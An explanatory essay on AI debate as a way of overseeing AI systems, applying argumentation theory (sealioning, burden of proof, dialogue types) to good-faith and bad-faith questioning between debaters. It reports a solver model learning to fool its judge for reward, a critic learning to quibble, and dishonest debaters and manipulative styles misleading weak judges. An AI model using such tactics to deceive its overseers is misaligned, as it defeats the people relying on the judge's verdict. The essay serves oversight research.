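# Good-Faith and Bad-Faith Persistent Questioning in AI Debate

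## How AI debate works and what questions do in it

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, or reasons less well, picks the winner. Developers can use the verdict to decide whether to trust an answer, or as a reward signal in training. The method is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people, or weaker models standing in for them, can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

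Debaters often challenge their opponents with questions, either asked outright or implied by an objection. Asking "Where does the text say that?" can expose a false claim, but asking it repeatedly about a point already answered can obscure a true one. Argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and should argue, offers rules for telling fair questioning from abuse. Applying these rules to AI debate requires knowing who speaks, who may ask questions, and what the judge does with the exchange.

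### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose flaws in the other's statements. The agents learn by self-play, in which copies of one system compete repeatedly, as AlphaZero did to master Go. After training, the system can state its answer without holding the debate.

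"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line from an enormous tree of possible arguments, rather than everything relevant to the choice. Because both debaters are trying to win, that line is evidence about the rest of the tree. A debater that changes its answer partway through, such as from Alaska to Hawaii, should lose.

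The scheme rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question to be settled case by case, but they also gave a mathematical reason for hope. Let q be the question and H a check that the judge can carry out quickly. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an x for which H(q, x) holds?", because the adviser supplies x and the judge checks it. With two opposed debaters, the judge can settle "is there an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every y?" Alice picks x, Bob picks y, and Alice wins only if her x survives every objection Bob could make. More rounds add more layers of this kind. With perfect play, and a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can decide any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in board games of limited length,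 but this guarantee does not extend to human judges and trained models.

In the original game, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Many experiments instead assign the sides so that one agent has to defend a wrong answer. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" refer to these roles rather than to the agents' character. The honest debater has the correct side and argues truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends a wrong or worse answer.

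### Who may ask questions

The 2018 game opens with a question, and everything after that is a statement. Later set-ups differ in who may ask questions.

In free-text debate, two debaters write speeches and a judge reads them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds with at most 150 words per speech. A debater can ask a question in a speech, but no rule obliges the opponent to answer. Because both debaters write at the same time, a reply can come no earlier than the next round, and a question in the last round gets none. Khan and colleagues also tried "interactive debate", in which the judge may ask for clarification after each round or direct a question to either side. It brought no improvement over ordinary debate, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) left it out of their own experiments in *On scalable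 oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Perhaps a judge who lacks the relevant knowledge also doesn't know how to ask good questions, though neither experiment tested this.

Structured debate narrows the dispute to a single claim that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a count of prime numbers. One debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of those fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and the other debater, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and they continue until one number remains and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty splits. Bob may challenge, Alice must answer, and every challenge must name its target. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving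 and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge who looks only where Bob alleges an error can check a circuit of a million logic gates by reading about 23 bits. In 2019 work that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, an OpenAI team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent.

Consultancy removes the second debater. A single model argues for an answer, and the judge questions it to try to find the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for comparison with debate. In the usual version, the experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In "open consultancy", the model argues for the answer it chooses. In both versions, only the judge can ask questions, and the judge knows less than the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*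 (2026) traces many of the judges' errors in the 2023 human consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

### How well debate helps a weak judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic running on the same model declared whether it agreed, two rounds of speeches followed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic. The judge asked no questions in it, because preliminary runs with such questions had shown no significant effect on accuracy. Performance was measured by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points on three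 of five pairings of debater and judge, and had no effect on the other two. The gain came mostly from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. It appeared only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. One judge that did not meet the second condition, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and in 16–31% with one.

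A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics and found gains on five of eight pairings. Those gains ranged from 2.5 to 10.9 points in plain accuracy.

These results have two drawbacks for the study of questioning. First, the critic was free to agree, so nobody had to defend a falsehood. A commenter on the update called the set-up a scaffolded grader, and Elasky and colleagues accepted that it was not adversarial. Second, they found that the rebuttal rounds, where persistent questioning takes place, added nothing. On the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening positions reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases.

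Later rounds did matter in an adversarial experiment with a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a solver model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a smaller, fixed judge model as reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. With a critic whose reward rose whenever the solver's fell, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Adding a rebuttal from the solver kept this weakened judge more reliable than a critique alone did, a benefit the ordinary judge had not shown. Follow-up seems to help most when the judge cannot work out the answer alone.

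Debate also made human judges more accurate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. They asked people about unfamiliar science and technology before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Random guessing would score 50%, so the debates mainly corrected mistaken beliefs and did not make readers reliable judges. Results varied among AI judges given no prior belief about the topic. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

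Earlier experiments had produced better results for debate, mostly because the debaters could see a text that the judges could not. Michael and colleagues reported 84% accuracy for debates between humans and 74% for human consultancy, where dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues reported 88% for human judges of AI debates and 78% for consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that on tasks without a hidden text, debate still beat consultancy but often did no better than a judge answering alone.

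### Attention and pinning down

A judge in any of these set-ups has little time and little text to work with. Khan and colleagues capped the whole transcript at 900 words. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had to cap the critic's speeches because, in early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at ever greater length and soon won almost every debate. Under such limits, a question uses up the opponent's words as well as the asker's, since a twenty-word question can call for a hundred-word answer. A question also directs the judge's attention, either to the flaw in an argument or, if it is a bad question, to something harmless.

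There is some direct evidence that human judges can be led in this way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, padding or fallacious reasoning. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure applies to manipulations selected as likely to work. None of the four styles consisted of questioning.

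The honest debater can also use questions to stop the opponent from changing its story. Irving and colleagues measured the benefit of fixing the opponent's claim in a game with handwritten digits. Two agents saw an image and revealed six of its pixels, one at a time, to a judge who saw nothing else. The honest agent won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest agent had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the dishonest agent could leave the digit open and win on any mistake by the judge. Part of the gap arose because the judge chose between two digits in the first version and among ten in the second. But making an opponent commit to an answer works in much the same way in a verbal debate, by reducing the number of stories left to refute.

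They also played an informal version in ordinary language, debating whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has to explain that spot, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each of Bob's answers gives her a new claim to test. She would have much less to test if he could ignore the rectangle and talk about the tail instead.

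### Commitment, challenge and burden of proof

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about whether a short computer program handles every list correctly. Alice says, "It crashes on an empty list." Bob asks, "Why should I accept that?" Alice answers, "Line 4 divides by the length of the list, which is zero." Bob replies, "The length is zero, but line 3 stops the program first." Argumentation theory has names for what Alice is doing in this exchange.

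Alice's opening line creates a commitment, which is a statement that she has accepted in the dialogue and that Bob can hold her to, whatever she privately believes. In a debate between AI systems, a judge can therefore enforce a commitment without knowing what a model believes, or whether it believes anything. Bob's first line is a challenge, which demands reasons but asserts nothing. Alice has to answer it because she carries the burden of proof, the duty to give reasons for her assertions when asked. Her reply gives a reason and adds a new commitment about line 4 of the program. Bob then accepts that the length is zero, which he cannot later dispute without retracting, and asserts something about line 3. If Alice challenges that assertion, he carries the burden of proof for it.

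A debater takes on a burden of proof by asserting something, so one who only asks questions takes on none. A debater who asks a clarifying question, such as "What do you mean by 'crashes'?", is seeking a meaning rather than reasons, and also commits to nothing. Questions are therefore attractive to a debater with a weak case.

### Three abuses

Stalling by clarification is asking what something means in order to put off an answer. For example, Alice has explained the fault in line 4, and Bob says, "Before I can respond, what exactly do you mean by 'divides'?" In a three-round debate, he needs to do this only twice. Training can produce a similar tactic even when no one intends it. The critic in the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues learned to quibble over ambiguities in the wording of problems, such as whether a number should be real or complex. This sometimes won a few of the judge's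 votes but rarely a majority.

A debater shifts the burden of proof by making an unsupported claim and expecting the other side to disprove it. For example, Bob claims that the program is correct, and when Alice asks why, he says, "It works unless you can prove that it doesn't."

A debater who is "just asking" suggests something without committing to it. Bob says, "I'm not accusing Alice of inventing line 4. I only wonder why she quotes so little of the code." The judge may remember the suspicion, and Bob has made no claim for Alice to refute.

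Whether such lines are abusive depends on what was said before them, not on their wording alone. "What do you mean by 'crashes'?" is a fair question if Alice has used the word both for a program that halts and for one that returns a wrong total, but it only delays the debate if she defined the word one line earlier.

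## What makes persistent questioning good faith or bad faith

Sealioning means wearing down or discrediting someone with polite, repeated demands for evidence or answers. The word comes from a 2014 strip in David Malki's webcomic Wondermark, in which a woman tells a friend she could do without sea lions. A sea lion overhears and politely asks for evidence that any sea lion has ever harmed her. He follows her home and keeps asking while she tries to eat breakfast and sleep, and he remarks that he has been polite while she has been rude. People soon applied the word to Gamergate, a harassment campaign that year in which crowds of strangers pressed women in the video game industry with seemingly innocent questions.

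Some readers of the Wondermark comic sided with the sea lion because the woman had insulted his whole species and would not say why. Malki replied in Wondermark's *2014 Errata* that the sea lion stands for people who choose to behave as he does. The readers still had a point about his first question, which is an ordinary challenge to something the woman had asserted. The questioning becomes a problem when he continues it with someone who never agreed to a discussion and can't get out of it. That objection doesn't apply to an AI debater, whose role is to answer its opponent, so if persistent questioning is abusive in a debate, it must be for a different reason.

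### Definitions of bad faith

Amy Johnson (2017) defines sealioning as persistent questioning by a malicious person who only pretends to want to learn. The questions often concern basic facts, side issues or information that is easy to find elsewhere, and the questioner loudly insists on reasonable debate. This exhausts the target's patience, attention and effort, and makes the target look unreasonable. *Just Asking! On “Friendly” Forms of Harassment* (Claeys, 2024) quotes this definition and partly disputes it.

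In *Can Real Social Epistemic Networks Deliver the Wisdom of Crowds?* (2020), Sullivan, Sondag and colleagues studied arguments about vaccines on Twitter. Only 12 of the 888 accounts in their second sample were not partisan. They define good faith, roughly, as a willingness to change one's views "in light of some conceivable evidence or argument" from the other side, and sealioning as a stream of invitations to debate from people who lack that willingness. They admit that a sealioner can appeal to John Stuart Mill, who warned that a truth nobody defends in open debate becomes dead dogma. But they reply that debate takes time, effort and emotional engagement, so more of it is not always better.

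Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025), in *Is this a bullshit question?*, ask whether the questioner cares about the answer. In what they call a bullshit question, the speaker is indifferent to the truth of any reply, is doing something other than asking, and tries to hide this. The clearest sign that a question is not of this kind is the speaker's willingness to be surprised. A teacher who asks a pupil to add 12 and 12 already knows the answer, but can still learn something from the reply. Robinson, Alfano and Astola also retell a possibly invented story in which an examiner asks the physicist Niels Bohr how to find a building's height with a barometer. The examiner expects an answer about air pressure, but Bohr suggests bribing the building's superintendent with the barometer. Someone can therefore ask a question in good faith even if they already know the answer.

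Claeys drops the requirement of malice. Her main example is a 2020 television interview with Sachli Gholamalizad, a Belgian-Iranian actress and playwright. The host was friendly and seemed eager to learn, but he asked her several times whether her experiences of racism were real or partly imagined, although evidence of such racism was easy to find and she had already explained herself. Gholamalizad could answer again, which tired her and took time from her work as an artist, or decline and appear to have no answer. Losing her temper would also have discredited her. Claeys concludes that the host did the same kind of harm as a malicious sea lion, and that he was responsible because someone preparing such an interview should have known better. She would not have objected if he had asked once, listened and moved on.

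Her judgement rests largely on her own reading of one interview, and people will disagree about what the host should have known. But the example shows that a questioner can put someone in a double bind without meaning to.

Dalla Rosa and Mancini (2024), in *Sincere and Insincere Arguing*, write about arguments rather than questions. Someone who argues takes responsibility for believing three things: the conclusion, the premises, and that the premises support the conclusion. The argument is sincere if the speaker believes all three and insincere otherwise, even if the speaker simply has no opinion on one of them. In one example, Sara gives Michael a reasonable argument for a conclusion while hiding a stronger argument that has led her to reject that conclusion. She is insincere because she doesn't believe the conclusion, even though she believes her premises and believes that they support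 it.

They contrast this with cooperative inquiry, in which people work together to find out whether something is true. For example, a mathematician shows a colleague a proof and says she isn't entirely convinced by it. She is not being insincere, because stating her doubt means she hasn't taken full responsibility for believing that the proof works.

Three separate criteria appear in these accounts: intention (what the questioner is trying to do), openness (whether any reply could change the questioner's mind), and effect (what the questioning does to the person who has to answer and to anyone watching). The television host fails on effect although his intentions were good. A prosecutor who is certain of a defendant's guilt may fail on openness and still ask a useful question.

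### Applying the criteria to AI debaters

Suppose good faith requires openness, meaning that some conceivable evidence would change the debater's view. A debater that is assigned a side and rewarded only for winning will defend that side whatever the evidence, so neither debater is in good faith, including the honest one.

A model's view may be separate from the side it argues, as a barrister's is, but that view is no use to a judge if it never affects what the model says. Letting debaters choose their own answers helps only at the start, because under the 2018 proposal a debater that changes its answer partway through should lose.

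A closed mind is not always bad for an inquiry. Robinson and colleagues mention research suggesting that a little bias on both sides of an adversarial inquiry can lead a group to consider more arguments. AI debate depends on something similar, with two opponents each committed to a side.

A debater can still be open in a narrower sense by conceding a particular point while keeping its side, as Bob does when he accepts that an empty list has length zero. The judge can see this concession because it is a commitment.

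Intention is harder to apply as a test. If bad faith means trying to discredit the other party, both debaters act in bad faith, because even the honest one discredits its opponent whenever it exposes a false claim. Counting only attempts to discredit a true answer would require the judge to already know which answer is true, which is what the debate is meant to establish.

The transcript also gives little evidence of intention. In *Of Course The Sea Lion Is Right*, Singal objects to people who use "sealioning" as an accusation, pointing out that nobody can look inside another person's head. With AI systems, it may be unclear what there is to find. A judge can still reject a quibble, for example from the critic that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained, without knowing whether the critic meant to obstruct the debate.

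Dalla Rosa and Mancini's definition of sincerity gives odd results in AI debate. It counts a model as insincere if it has no opinion of its own and argues for the correct answer because the experimenters assigned it, but as sincere if it mistakenly believes the wrong answer it argues for. Dalla Rosa and Mancini point out that a sincere speaker can give a bad argument and an insincere speaker a good one, and that only speakers know the beliefs behind their words.

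Their definition also doesn't cover someone who only asks questions, because a challenge creates no commitment to compare with a belief. We could extend it using Robinson and colleagues' suggestion that a question expresses a desire to know. But debaters mostly ask questions for the judge's benefit, so even the honest debater's best questions would count as insincere.

The criterion of effect needs some adjustment for AI debate. Johnson and Claeys describe people who become tired, lose their temper or neglect their own work, and an AI debater does none of these things. But persistent questioning can still use up its words and the judge's attention.

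Suppose each debater gets three 150-word speeches, the limit Khan and colleagues set. In the first round, Bob asks Alice to explain something she has already explained, and he repeats the question in the second. If she spends 60 words on it in each of her remaining speeches, she uses 120 of her last 300 words. If she ignores it, the judge may decide that she has no answer. Gholamalizad faced the same double bind, except that the limited resource was patience rather than words.

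A good question can hurt the debater who has to answer it as much as a bad-faith one does. If Alice asks Bob to support a false claim he has made, she uses up his words and makes him look bad, and she is right to do so. Researchers who know the correct answers can compare many debates to measure whether a style of questioning makes judges less accurate, but a judge deciding a single debate can't make that comparison.

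### A test for the question instead of the questioner

Claeys writes that sealioning becomes recognisable when questioners given clear information refuse to acknowledge it and keep asking much the same thing. This part of her account carries over well to AI debate, where a judge can check a transcript for this behaviour.

Her condition about what the questioner should have known is also easier to apply in AI debate. People can argue at length about what a television host should know about racism, but an AI debater can read everything its opponent has said, so it has no excuse for overlooking an answer. Claeys thinks the audience is in the best position to stop a sea lion, for example by pointing out the answers already given. The judge could do the same in a debate.

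These points suggest a test that does not depend on the debater's state of mind. A question is legitimate if the opponent could give an answer that would help settle the dispute and is not already in the transcript. An answer helps if it leads either side to make or withdraw a relevant commitment, or gives the judge something relevant to check. This test is an inference from Claeys's remarks on repetition and the idea of being willing to be surprised. Neither paper proposes it, and someone would have to try it on real transcripts to see how well it works.

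Robinson and colleagues discuss a scene from the film *My Cousin Vinny* that illustrates the difference between judging a question and judging the person who asks it. A prosecutor asks Mona Lisa Vito, an expert witness on cars, for the ignition timing of a 1955 Chevrolet with a particular engine. She replies that Chevrolet did not make that engine until 1962, and gives the timing for a later model that did have it. Robinson and colleagues criticise the prosecutor because he cared only about humiliating her. He fails on both intention and openness, but his question passes the test because her reply gave the court good evidence that she was an expert.

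The test has weaknesses. A weak judge may not recognise an adequate answer and may then think a repeated question is still open. A dishonest debater can also invent new questions about minor details, which is why the answer has to bear on the main dispute. A question that passes the test can still help to settle the debate in favour of the wrong side.

### Four difficult questioners

The criteria give different results for four kinds of questioner.

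| Questioner | Intention | Openness | Effect on the opponent | Could an answer help to settle the dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | Good | Open | Loses words | Only if the transcript lacks the answer |
| Hostile but right | Bad | Closed | Loses words and, deservedly, credibility | Yes |
| Repeats an answered question | Unclear | Apparently closed | Loses words and perhaps, unfairly, credibility | Not without a new reason for asking |
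| Senses a flaw but can't name it | Good | Open | Loses words, perhaps for nothing | Yes, if it narrows the search |

In the earlier dispute about the computer program, if line 3 only prints a warning instead of stopping the program, Alice is right that line 4 crashes on an empty list.

A confused debater might miss that Alice named the line that does the division, and ask which line it is. The question fails the test, but Alice can answer it in two words, and the judge has no reason to treat the mistake as misconduct. If the debater kept asking, the burden on Alice would be the same as if it were stalling. Claeys makes this point about well-meaning questioners, and it is a reason to stop the question without accusing anyone of bad faith.

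A hostile questioner can still be right to persist. Suppose Alice cares only about making Bob look foolish, and she demands, "Quote the command in line 3 that stops the program." Bob must either produce the command or fail to do so in front of the judge, and either outcome helps settle the dispute. If he replies with a remark about line 7, she can fairly ask again.

Repetition is abusive when Bob asks "But why would an empty list cause a crash?" after Alice has explained the division and he has not disputed her explanation. A similar question, "If line 3 stops the program, why would line 4 cause a crash?", is not abusive because it raises a new objection for Alice to answer.

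A debater can also have a good reason to repeat a question word for word. Police officers often ask a suspect the same question several times, as Robinson and colleagues note, and a changed answer can expose a false story. When a debater cross-examines an earlier copy of its opponent, a second answer that contradicts the first would also be informative to the judge.

The hardest case is a debater who senses a flaw but can't name it. Honest debaters face this problem with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose Bob offers a twelve-step proof that the program handles every list, and Alice suspects a mistake but can't find it. If she asks what value the program holds after step 6, she may learn from the answer which half of the proof to examine. She makes no progress by only repeating that she isn't convinced.

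Alice could openly admit her doubt, like the mathematician in Dalla Rosa and Mancini's example. But the mathematician's colleague wanted to find the truth with her, whereas Bob will use Alice's admission against her. The judge also cannot tell Alice's sincere doubt from a pretended doubt about a sound proof. The test can only require each question to narrow the search, and it may be unclear whether a question does so when the argument is loosely worded.

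### Related tactics

In a Gish gallop, one side makes weak claims faster than the other can refute them. It resembles sealioning because rebutting a bad claim usually takes more words than making it. But the person making the claims carries the burden of proof for each one, so Alice can pick one and demand support, and the judge can disregard any that remain unsupported. A debater who only asks questions makes no claims for her to challenge.

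A filibuster delays a decision by prolonging discussion. Claeys compares sealioning to one because nobody has to act while people are still talking. In a debate with a fixed number of rounds, delay alone achieves little because the judge will decide at the end regardless. It becomes useful when it keeps the opponent from making its best argument. Unlike a filibuster, needless questions use up the opponent's speaking time rather than the questioner's own.

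Evasive answering is an abuse by the person who answers. Alice asks which command stops the program, and Bob says that good programmers always plan for empty lists. When she asks again, he complains that she is repeating herself, though he hasn't answered her question. A judge who only counted repeated questions would blame Alice, so the judge has to compare each question with the previous answer.

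## Types of dialogue and the questions each type allows

The test in the last section is whether an answer would help settle the dispute. But people also talk for other reasons, and a question that helps one conversation can ruin another. In their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue, each defined by its starting situation, the parties' own goals and the goal they share. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno 2007) reprints the original table, which supplies the first four columns below. The last column applies the scheme to repeated questioning.

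| Type | Starting situation | Each party's goal | Shared goal | What repeated questioning does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting opinions | Persuade the other | Resolve the conflict by argument | Draws out reasons, but adds nothing once a reason stands undisputed |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Find a proof or destroy one | More knowledge, and agreement on it | Checks each step before anyone builds on it |
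| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Get the best terms | Make a deal | Reveals what the other side wants, or presses it to give way |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | Spread the knowledge | Fills gaps, but wastes time once the information is clear |
| Deliberation | A need for action | Influence the outcome | Reach a decision | Tests proposals, but can delay an urgent choice |
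| Eristic (quarrelling) | Conflict and antagonism | Hit the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | A provisional peace | Embarrasses or exhausts the opponent, as intended |

The types also differ in what a questioner can demand, as Walton explains in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*. In a persuasion dialogue, each party has a thesis from the start and must argue for its assertions when asked. An inquiry has a higher standard of proof because the parties hope never to reopen the question. Deliberation starts with a problem, such as where to have dinner, so nobody has anything to defend until someone makes a proposal. The others may then ask for reasons, and the proposer must give them or withdraw the proposal.

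### Examination and the Socratic dialogues

An oral exam or a job interview assesses the person answering, even when the questions are about chemistry or accounting. *Examination dialogue* (Walton, 2006) offers a framework for this kind of questioning, which is most prominent in law and in arguments that rest on expert opinion. The questioner seeks information from a source and also checks whether the source is reliable, for example by comparing an answer with the source's earlier answers or with known facts.

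*Discovering Inconsistency through Examination Dialogues* (Dunne, Doutre and Bench-Capon) adds examination to the six types of dialogue. In its model, the questioner wins by exposing an inconsistency in the answers. *Asking the Right Question* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2008) later described the purpose of examination as finding out a person's reasons for a belief, rather than the belief itself. Walton prefers to call examination a mixture of information-seeking and persuasion. *About Old and New Dialectic* (Krabbe and van Laar, 2007) counts it as persuasion if the examinee is defending a claim to expertise, and as inquiry if the examinee is open-minded about their own ability.

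Krabbe and van Laar also find an early version in Aristotle, who described a discussion in which a layperson questions a supposed expert. The layperson needs no special knowledge, only premises that the answerer agrees any expert would know. A judge questioning a consultant is in much the same position. A known danger is that a skilful questioner can also trip up a real expert and appear the wiser.

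Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates questions people who claim to know things, are hard to classify. Most look like joint inquiries into a question such as "What is courage?" But as Krabbe (2001) points out in *Meeting in the House of Callias*, Socrates refutes the person as well as the thesis, because people who think they know something will not try to learn it. Walton and Krabbe list the Socratic dialogue as a mixed type. The parties share the goal of producing new ideas, but each also tries to refute the other or avoid being refuted.

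Krabbe finds five types of dialogue in Plato's *Protagoras*. Socrates seeks information when he asks Protagoras, a famous teacher, what a young man would gain by studying with him. They also have a dispute, because Socrates doubts that the lessons are a good idea. The conversation is also a public examination of Protagoras's expertise and an inquiry into whether excellence can be taught. When Protagoras answers one question with an irrelevant speech, Socrates threatens to leave, and they negotiate the rules. They agree to take turns asking questions and to have the audience intervene if Protagoras wanders from the point.

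By the end, Socrates' questions have worn Protagoras down to answering with grunts and nods. An observer who saw only this might accuse Socrates of sealioning, but his questions were still open in the sense of the last section, since he changed his mind too. He began by denying that excellence can be taught and finished by arguing that it is a kind of knowledge, which implies that it can be taught.

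Caminada's *On the formalization Socratic dialogue* compares Socrates's method with critical interviews and the cross-examination of witnesses. In all three, sharp questions more or less force the other person to make commitments that may lead to a contradiction. An honest debater needs to press a vague opponent in this way.

### Shifts between types

A dialectical shift is a change, open or concealed, from one dialogue type or division of roles to another. Many shifts are harmless. For example, two people deliberating about how to hang a picture decide they need a hammer and a nail, and then negotiate over who will fetch which. The negotiation helps them carry out their plan. But when a pay negotiation turns into a quarrel, the quarrel makes a deal harder to reach.

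According to Krabbe and van Laar, Walton accepts a shift between dialogues if the new dialogue serves the goals of the old one, the speaker makes the change clear, and the other party agrees to it, at least implicitly. He also allows brief interruptions after which the original dialogue can resume.

Walton explains many fallacies as shifts that break these conditions. A fallacy can look like a good argument because the same words would be acceptable in another type of dialogue. A threat, for example, may be a normal move in a negotiation, but it gives nobody a reason to believe a disputed claim. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton, 1993) applies the idea to loaded questions too. "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" is reasonable if the respondent has already admitted to cheating.

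A challenge can carry out a concealed shift. In an example that Walton and Macagno discuss, a wife offers to cook if her husband washes the dishes, and he replies, "Why should I?" She has made an offer, which he could accept, reject or counter with another. He responds as if she had made a claim that she must now prove. (Answering a challenge with "Why not?" is a related move, which reverses the roles of the two parties.)

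In some shifts, a speaker phrases an attack as a question. In 1989 John Turner, leader of the opposition in the Canadian parliament, asked the finance minister why he did not apply a proposed sales tax to all the lies his party had told in the last election. Turner said this would eliminate the deficit overnight. The minister replied that he had heard no question, only abuse. Probably no answer would have told parliament anything about the tax. Walton agrees with the minister and treats the remark as a shift from debate to quarrel.

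### One question asked three times

Suppose Alice asks Bob three times, "What does line 3 do when the list is empty?"

In a persuasion dialogue about whether the program works, Bob answers Alice's question by saying that line 3 stops the program, and he quotes the command. Alice doesn't dispute the quotation but asks again, and Bob repeats his answer. By the third time she asks, Bob has already met his burden of proof and Alice has raised no new doubt, so her questioning is abusive.

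Now suppose Bob says he has studied the program, and the judge wants to know whether to rely on him. Alice asks her question about line 3 at the start, again after some questions about other lines, and once more at the end. Bob first says that line 3 stops the program, then that it prints a warning, then that it stops the program. The judge learns that Bob is unreliable about line 3, which only repeating the question could show. The judge would have learned less from consistent answers, since a false story can also be consistent.

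The wording and the number of repetitions are the same in both cases, but the issue is the program in the first case and Bob in the second. We therefore have to decide which issue the answers are supposed to settle before we can apply the test from the last section. Otherwise, a debater caught repeating itself can always claim to be examining its opponent.

Examination also works differently on a language model, because a model that can read its first answer can copy it. Some forms of cross-examination allow the questioner to avoid this by putting the question to separate copies of the model.

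### Where AI debate fits

AI debate combines features of several types of dialogue. Developers use it to find the right answer, as in an inquiry, by having two parties argue over conflicting opinions, as in a persuasion dialogue. Its zero-sum rewards resemble those of a quarrel, with both debaters performing for an onlooker. Cross-examination resembles an examination. Consultancy begins as information-seeking and becomes an examination once the judge suspects the consultant is defending a wrong answer.

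The closest match in Walton and Krabbe's scheme is another mixed type, which they call debate. It combines persuasion with quarrelling in front of a third party. Walton writes that each participant's real goal is to persuade that third party, and that they can succeed without very rational arguments. He thinks a good debate should come close to a critical discussion, a persuasion dialogue that aims to resolve a disagreement by reasoned argument.

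A judge changes the purpose of a challenge. In an ordinary persuasion dialogue, Alice has to argue from premises that Bob accepts. In AI debate, she can win without convincing Bob if the judge accepts her premises. Hahn and Oaksford have asked why every claim in a persuasion dialogue needs its own burden of proof, when someone who ignores a challenge already risks failing to persuade. Walton replies that the rule makes more sense with an audience, because a party that cannot defend its claims looks weak to the people deciding between the two sides. A dishonest questioner also relies on the judge seeing the other side as weak when it cannot defend its claims.

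### Whether a judge could spot abuse as a shift

Walton proposes identifying the type of dialogue at the start and judging later moves by that type's rules, even if the conversation has since changed. This works when a negotiation turns into a quarrel. In AI debate, both debaters argue to win from the start, so there may be no later change for the judge to notice.

Krabbe and van Laar explain that Walton's method can give only a conditional verdict on moves in mixed dialogues. A move that is legitimate as a contribution to one type of dialogue may be illegitimate as a contribution to another. For example, Alice's third question about line 3 would be acceptable as examination but not as persuasion, so the judge still wouldn't know what to do about it.

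Krabbe and van Laar also reject the requirement to go back to the start of a conversation. They think evaluators should choose the rules that suit their own purposes. This is useful for AI debate because its designers know their purpose. They could tell the judge to apply the rules of persuasion dialogue throughout, except in marked periods of cross-examination. The protocol would then make each shift clear, and the debaters would accept the shifts by taking part. Alice could no longer defend a repeated question in her main speech by calling it examination.

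A judge following these instructions could notice when a debater stopped discussing the program and started questioning its opponent's honesty. Stalling would be harder to catch, because a debater that keeps asking about line 3 stays on the subject and appears to be continuing the same dialogue. The judge could tell that the question adds nothing only by checking the earlier answers.

### Objections to the typology

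The disagreement over examination dialogue shows that even specialists are unsure where the boundaries between types lie, and ordinary speakers may not draw them at all. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) reports a survey of 286 American students, who rated how well statements such as "I try to make a deal with the other person" described their own behaviour. Persuasion scored highest, averaging 82 out of 100, and quarrelling lowest. Students who sought information also tended to negotiate, deliberate and inquire. Cionea, Hample and Fink had earlier found correlations between persuasion, negotiation and information-seeking so high that they questioned whether people can tell these types apart. But such correlations are weak evidence of confusion, because someone who often does two things may still know the difference between them.

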